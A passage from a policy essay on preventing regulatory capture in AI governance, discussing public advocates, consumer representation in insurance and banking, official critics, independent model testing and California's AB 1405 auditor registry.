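They describe their case as "purely theoretical", and it leaves the difficult choice of which group to empower. They mention other scholars' suggestions that parties could name their preferred groups in election manifestos, or that citizens could receive vouchers to give to the groups they trust. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that the scheme is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare.

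Choosing which group to admit would be especially hard in AI regulation. A nonprofit that can check a test of a model's hacking ability probably belongs to the circle that developed the frontier approach, while a tenants' union would bring a different view of the problem but couldn't check the test. Admitting both would help, but it would slow decisions and give more people access to dangerous information.

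A public advocate is a government office that represents consumers in another agency's proceedings. Many American states set up such offices in the 1970s and 1980s to argue about electricity and telephone prices. An AI advocate could argue for people denied a job or a loan by software. But the office would need proceedings to take part in, and much of frontier policy consists of voluntary agreements between governments and companies, which involve no hearings. The office also couldn't comment on a testing framework that the White House won't publish.

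### How outside groups fared in insurance and banking

The best evidence on these schemes comes from American insurance. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, studied public advocates and programmes that support consumer groups, for instance by giving them seats on advisory panels or paying their costs (*Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*). *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) says he found considerable potential in several of them and thought the two most successful forms might work best together. The representatives needed a shared purpose, expertise and public legitimacy.

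They also need money. PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned By Insurers* (2009) reports consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum's complaint about the national association of state insurance regulators. The association budgeted $120,000 a year for consumer participation, which he said was less than one industry lobbyist's salary. It dealt with more than a thousand industry representatives, many of them former regulators, and only a handful of consumer representatives, mostly volunteers. Birnbaum was arguing for his own side, but an imbalance this large would be a problem even if he had exaggerated it.

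Birnbaum later pressed the same regulators for AI rules that would address proxy discrimination, in which an insurer uses an apparently neutral fact, such as a credit record, that stands in for race or age. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators defend close relationships with industry*, the regulators produced a consensus document that one of them called "not the last word, just the next word". Birnbaum criticised their lack of progress. His access let him raise an everyday harm with officials, which most frontier forums didn't do, but he couldn't make them act on it.

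In a similar case from banking, the regulator of national banks proposed two rules in 2003 that would override more state law, and received over 2,700 comment letters. Kwak reports that most of the individually written letters opposed the rules, as did a majority in every category of respondent except one part of the banking industry. The regulator made some changes but kept the central provision.

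Outside groups did better after the 2008 crisis, when the public was paying attention. *From outsiders to insiders* (Kastner, 2017) finds that newly mobilised groups turned some of their main goals into policy where industry had less influence, but largely failed to strengthen supervisors' duty to protect consumers. Keeping up the pressure is also expensive. A coalition of hundreds of American groups took part in the congressional debate on financial reform, but once agencies began writing the detailed rules, companies could send far more people than the coalition could.

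### Reviewers and official critics

Another approach is to make officials defend their reasoning to someone who doesn't share their contacts. In the United States, a White House office already reviews the costs and benefits of major regulations. Legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz think the office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry, and they want it to also examine cases where agencies fail to act. That would suit AI, where governments are often accused of overlooking a remedy. But a White House that wants light regulation can use a review to weaken an agency's findings, which is what critics fear will happen with the testing centre's informal reports.

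Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, independent of AI providers, advises the Commission on general-purpose models. The panel can send a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category. It can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

The panel gives officials a source of technical advice other than developers, since no developer employs its members. But this independence rule excludes most people who have seen a frontier model being built, and it may miss indirect ties, such as an academic's reliance on a company for computing. Because the panel's alerts concern dangerous models, it is better placed to correct the Commission about a particular model than to ask whether the money would do more good in hospital security.

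A regulatory contrarian could question developers' framings. *Regulatory Contrarians* (McDonnell and Schwarcz, 2011) uses the term for a person or office with privileged access to a regulator, an independent budget or staff, and the job of reporting publicly or privately on what the regulator is getting wrong. Financial regulation has several kinds, including ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and research bodies. The paper claims only that contrarians can "modestly limit" the risk that regulators fail to adapt.

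Modest expectations of official critics are justified. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission was one such critic, and found that the agency had barely used its powers over investment banks. The report came out on 25 September 2008, ten days after Lehman Brothers failed. An earlier report might have helped, but the agency could still have ignored it.

In Britain, a contrarian office could have asked in the summer of 2023 why the frontier approach was missing from the government's comparison of options. Today it could publish a yearly list of harms that the AI Security Institute doesn't test for, with an estimate of what other remedies would cost. The office would be cheap, but officials might treat its report as a formality, or it might delay an urgent decision with weak objections.

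Officials can reduce some of their dependence on developers' framings themselves. Kwak cites an experiment in which people playing opponents in a lawsuit listed the weaknesses in their own case. This removed their bias towards their own side and made them more likely to settle. Governments could similarly require whoever writes a major AI proposal to write the case against it before a minister approves it.

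### Tests and computing outside developers' control

Britain's AI Security Institute can already measure a model's hacking ability with its own simulated network, so it doesn't have to accept a developer's score. Such tests are expensive to maintain because models soon master them, and the institute still depends on developers to hand over unreleased models.

A government that owns a hacking test would still have to fund tests for other dangers to escape developers' framing. It could check hiring tools for racial bias, for example, or follow workers for several years to see whether they lose skills.

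Publicly funded computing would let universities do some of this work without asking a company for help. Wei and colleagues recommend it, and California's planned CalCompute cluster is one attempt to provide it. At the chip prices assumed earlier, training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $140 million, which few public programmes could afford repeatedly. Testing is much cheaper. If a million tokens cost $10, ten attempts at the British network simulation, using 100 million tokens each, would cost $10,000.

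With enough computing power, researchers could study open models freely, but to study the most advanced closed models they would also need the developer's permission or a legal right of access.

### Who pays the auditor

California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before auditing compliance with the state's AI laws. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said that the industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

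The law forbids audits by anyone with a financial or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what they are auditing. They must describe the audit's limitations in each report and keep their reports for at least ten years.

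Legislators weakened the rule on auditors' future jobs. An earlier version of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before working for the company they had audited. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer afterward therefore has a reason to be lenient. The 12-month wait would have reduced that temptation, but it might have deterred some of the few people qualified to do the work.

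The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports a state estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, which is between half and all of the federal testing centre's budget. Registration fees will cover some of the registry's cost. Unlike Illinois, California doesn't require developers to have an audit, so for now the state may be paying to supervise a service that few companies buy.

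AB 1405 also lets the company choose and pay its auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, run by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, suggests that this matters. Factories there normally hired their own auditors to measure their pollution. The experiment gave some factories an auditor chosen at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

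A government could do the same for AI by charging developers a compulsory fee and assigning the evaluators itself. The money would still come from industry, as it would under Hassabis's standards body, but no developer could withdraw it after a bad report. The same fund could pay for evaluators embedded in companies, an idea on which Newsom asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026. But because officials would choose the evaluators, a government that wanted reassuring results could pick ones likely to give them.

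### Remedies that don't depend on a finding of capture

Most of these measures would be useful even if every official in 2023 had been persuaded by good arguments. Developers can be sincerely wrong about what their models can do, and a separate test would catch the mistake. A written comparison of remedies helps a well-informed minister as well as a captured one. Paying people who represent tenants or patients would tell officials about everyday harms that laboratory tests don't measure.

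A long ban on hiring from developers might be worth the loss of expertise if capture is severe. But if officials depend on developers mainly because nobody else understands the models, a ban would make them more dependent. The evidence that former employees have favoured their old companies is weak, so governments have better reasons to start with independent tests, independent pay for evaluators and an official critic.
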